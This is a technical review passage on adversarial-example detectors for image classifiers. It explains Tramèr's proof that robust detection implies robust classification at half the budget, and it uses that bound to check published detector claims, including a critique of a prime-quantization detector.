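No independent test of RADAR seems to have been published. Two similar detectors did much worse. Tramèr and colleagues studied one that trains a separate detector for each class on attacked images. Its designers reported that one version withstood 30% of adaptive attacks and another 55%. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the attack objective, which had spent effort on irrelevant classes, and the figures fell to 11% and 37%. They had expected the defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It was still one of the few defences whose robustness they couldn't reduce to nearly zero.

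In *Learning to Verify*, the detector is a second classifier, trained to recover the correct label from images that fool the first. It flags an image if it gives the first classifier's label too little probability. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful PGD attacks aimed at both networks got past the detector, at a false positive rate of about 5.5%. This is far worse than RADAR's result but far better than the 99.8% that got through without adaptive training in a separate comparison.

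The protection didn't extend to a different norm, so a defender who trains on attacks still has to guess which kind will come. The detector had trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and an $L_2$ version of CW got past it 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, 95% on SVHN and 38% on STL-10. The STL-10 figure may be lower because the attack's $L_2$ limit of 3.0 is tighter for larger pictures. The training budget allows an $L_2$ change of up to 1.74 on a 32 by 32 picture, well below 3.0, but up to 5.2 on a 96 by 96 picture.

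## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than correct classification. A detector that withstands every change up to a size of epsilon can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to half that size. The classifier needs no further training data, but it may take impossibly long to run. Detection appears easier because a detector only has to flag an attack, while a robust classifier has to identify what the image showed before the attack.

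### What counts as robust

A plain classifier $C$ fails on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if any change within the budget makes it wrong. Its robust error is the share of images on which this happens:

$$R_C(\epsilon) = \Pr\left[\,C(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\,\right].$$

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system $g$, which either labels an input or rejects it, written $\bot$. This system fails if it mislabels or rejects the clean image, or if it accepts some changed version and gives it the wrong label:

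$$R_g(\epsilon) = \Pr\left[\,g(x) \neq y \text{ or } g(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\,\right].$$

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. Because a rejected clean image counts as a failure, a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

### Building the classifier

Given a possibly attacked image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs $g$ on $\hat x$. If $g$ gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
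2. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose $g$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat x$. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because the clean image is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

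$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - \hat x\| + \|\hat x - x'\| \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon,$$

so $g$ labels $x'$ correctly too. The classifier is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at $\epsilon$, which means that $R_C(\epsilon/2) \le R_g(\epsilon)$. Its error on clean images is no higher than the detector's.

For example, suppose a clean cat is at 0 on a line and a clean dog is at 10. The system answers "cat" below 2 and "dog" above 8, and rejects everything from 2 to 8. An attacker who moves either animal by up to 8 never gets a wrong label, so the system is robust at a distance of 8. The classifier built from it should then withstand changes of up to 4.

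| Input | System with detector | Accepted inputs within 4 | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the clean cat | cat | not needed | cat |
| 4, the cat moved by 4 | rejects | 0 to 2, all "cat" | cat |
| 6, the dog moved by 4 | rejects | 8 to 10, all "dog" | dog |
| 5 | rejects | 1 to 2 "cat", 8 to 9 "dog" | either |

Detection is easier than correct classification at the same attack budget. An attacker can produce an input at 5 by moving either the cat or the dog by 5. No classifier can withstand changes of up to 8 here, because that input could have come from either animal, but a detector can reject it without deciding which.

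Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

### Building a detector from a classifier

The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input if the classifier gives a different label to some point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker moves an image by $\epsilon$, the midpoint between the original and attacked images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the attacked image, the detector rejects that image.

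Building a detector from a robust classifier lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images around which the classifier isn't robust.

### Would a very slow classifier be a breakthrough?

Nobody knows a reliable way to search all the images near a given one for an image that a neural network accepts, so the new classifier is mostly theoretical. One could object that its existence proves little, because people can recognise slightly altered photographs and robust classification was presumably possible anyway.

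Tramèr replies that the reduction gives an explicit recipe for turning a detector into a classifier, and that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust just by giving them more computation. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Earlier work proved that robust classification on one artificial task needs more training examples than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. The reduction uses a finished detector and adds computation only when it classifies an image, which makes a large gain in robustness even more surprising.

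This evidence is suggestive, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open. A detector could in principle run quickly on a task for which every robust classifier is slow. Some results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient robust classifiers can't exist for certain artificial data, but these results don't carry over to detectors.

### Checking published claims

The reduction lets a reader compare a new detector with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly. Tramèr converts a detector's published figures with the bound

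$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error}).$$

For example, the CIFAR-10 detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* missed at most 19% of attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 4, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. Its classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. Together, these error rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

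Tramèr did this for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows those mentioned in earlier sections. Accuracies are in per cent, and budgets are in $L_\infty$ unless marked.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | 99 | 72 |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | 43 | 36 |
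| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| Logits under noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | 67 | 54 |
| NIC | ImageNet | 2/255 | 68 | 55 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76 | 30 |

Some of the 12 exceed the best classifier only slightly. One ImageNet detector, for example, implies 7% where the best classifier had 5%. At the other extreme, the detector with the 56% figure was also claimed to withstand $L_2$ changes of 8.9 on MNIST, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can usually replace the digit with a real one from another class.

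The check relies on stronger claims than most of the papers made. Many tested only static attacks, whose results Tramèr treats as approximations of the worst case. Some of the budgets also look like averages rather than limits. The 2.7 for KD+BU, for example, matches the average size of the CW changes in the original test. The check is better read as showing that the detection rates can't hold for every attack within those budgets, unless the detectors contain an unnoticed breakthrough. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded several of these detectors.

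A detector can pass the check without being robust. Roth and colleagues' detector passed it comfortably, but an adaptive attack cut its detection rate to zero.

### The same comparison with newer classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since 2021. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 70.69% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The record is probably higher, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks what seems to be the same network fifth on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a range of only 27% to 64% for robust networks at this budget, presumably because it covers a different selection of networks.

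The Mahalanobis detector still implies an implausibly robust classifier. That classifier would need 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and therefore at least 81% at 8/255, since robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. This is ten points above the 2023 network. None of the robust networks in *VanillaBench* can match NIC's 96% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 either, because their accuracy is at most 94% even on clean images.

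On ImageNet, NIC's claim may no longer look implausible. *VanillaBench* reports a network with 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under attack, presumably at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 should lie between the two, and could well exceed the 68% that NIC's claim implies. The claim for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% at 5/255, which is still far too high. Updating the remaining rows would require attacking today's networks at the table's half-budgets, which aren't the standard ones.

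### What the reduction doesn't rule out

The reduction doesn't apply to a detector that catches only static FGSM, PGD or CW examples. Suppose the system on the line also returns "dog" in a small gap between 5 and 5.1. If a static attack always moves the cat to 8, the detector catches it every time. The classifier built from this system may still fail when the cat moves to 3, though, because its search could find the gap and return "dog". So a claim to detect 99% of static PGD examples may well be true, but it doesn't imply a robust classifier.

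The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The norms in this literature obey it, but the usual measure for adversarial patches (small areas the attacker can repaint freely) doesn't. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

### Detectors with proofs

For each image it counts as robust, a certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget succeeds. Its accuracy can't collapse under a better attack, so certified defences give a cleaner comparison of detection and classification. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter from 2021.

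| Budget | Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | not given |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | not given | 32% |

The detector at 8/255 does about as well as the classifier at 4/255, and the detector at 16/255 does about as well as the classifier at 8/255, which matches the factor of two that the reduction predicts. At the same budget of 8/255, the detector does about four percentage points better than the classifier, although the two systems differ in more than the option to reject. The match isn't strong evidence for the argument about computation, because more computation clearly helps certification. Given unlimited time, one could check every image within the budget.

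### Prime quantization and Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Kaul and colleagues claim to prove the broader result that adversarial changes unavoidably leave a detectable inconsistency between two representations of an image. The first is the network's activations. The second is the image with each pixel value, in hundredths, rounded to a neighboring prime number. For example, 0.38 lies between 0.37 and 0.41 because 37 and 41 are the primes on either side of 38, and a secret bit determines which of the two values the pixel takes.

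The detector finds the image's nearest clean neighbours in each representation and compares the two sets using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This pairs up the points of the two sets to make the average squared difference between corresponding distances as small as possible. If one set has two neighbours 3 apart and the other has two neighbours 1 apart, the squared difference is 4, but the squared Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 2 because half of the comparisons involve a point's distance to itself, which is zero in both sets.

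Kaul and colleagues prove an upper limit on this score for clean images and a lower limit for attacked ones:

$$\text{clean} \le 4\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)(U_A + U_P)^2, \qquad \text{attacked} \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\left(\max(\gamma - D,\, 0)\right)^2.$$

$K$ is the number of neighbours, and $U_A$ and $U_P$ are limits on how far a clean image's neighbours lie from it in the activations and the prime representation, respectively. For the attacked image, $\gamma$ is the gap in distance between an inner and an outer group of neighbours in the activations, $\theta$ is the share of neighbours in the outer group, and $D$ is the largest distance between two neighbours in the prime representation. The limits hold with high probability under further assumptions. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, a threshold between them separates clean from attacked images.

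The proof doesn't establish that this ever happens. With eight neighbours and $U_A = U_P = 1$, the clean score can be as high as 14, so $\gamma - D$ would have to exceed 5.3. The paper's only general estimate of $\gamma$ takes the same gap for the clean image, which can't exceed 1 in this example, and subtracts twice the distance the attack moves the activations. The guaranteed attacked score is then at most 0.5. The same problem arises for any values of $U_A$ and $U_P$. Kaul and colleagues measured a gap of 3.567 in an experiment, but that doesn't bound the gap for attacks they didn't test.

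They also state that the margin grows with the attack's budget, but their assumption only limits how far the activations move on average and doesn't require them to move at all. Their estimate of $\gamma$ shrinks as the budget grows. An attack that leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged in both representations wouldn't affect the score, because the score depends only on distances among the neighbours. One of the supporting theorems assumes that the neighbours in the prime representation don't change.

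The detector they tested is more complex than the one in the proof. It computes six numbers per image and passes them to a support vector machine trained partly on attacks. Their adaptive attacker, which knows everything except the secret bits, lowered detection to between 84% and 90%. But this attacker tries to keep the activations close to those of the original image while changing the label, which is probably much harder than imitating a clean image of the wrong class.

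None of this conflicts with the reduction, because Kaul and colleagues haven't shown that their detector catches every successful change within a budget. If they had, the reduction would turn the detector into a robust classifier at half that budget. Keeping the bits secret wouldn't prevent this, because the result extends to randomized systems, as Tramèr notes. The new classifier could search for a nearby image that most choices of the secret bits accept with the same label.

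The same check applies to their test results. The detector caught 96.6% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack, apparently at 8/255, and their figures imply that about 91.6% of clean images passed with the correct label. If the detector did as well against every attack of that size, its robust accuracy would be at least 88%. That would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier in 2021.
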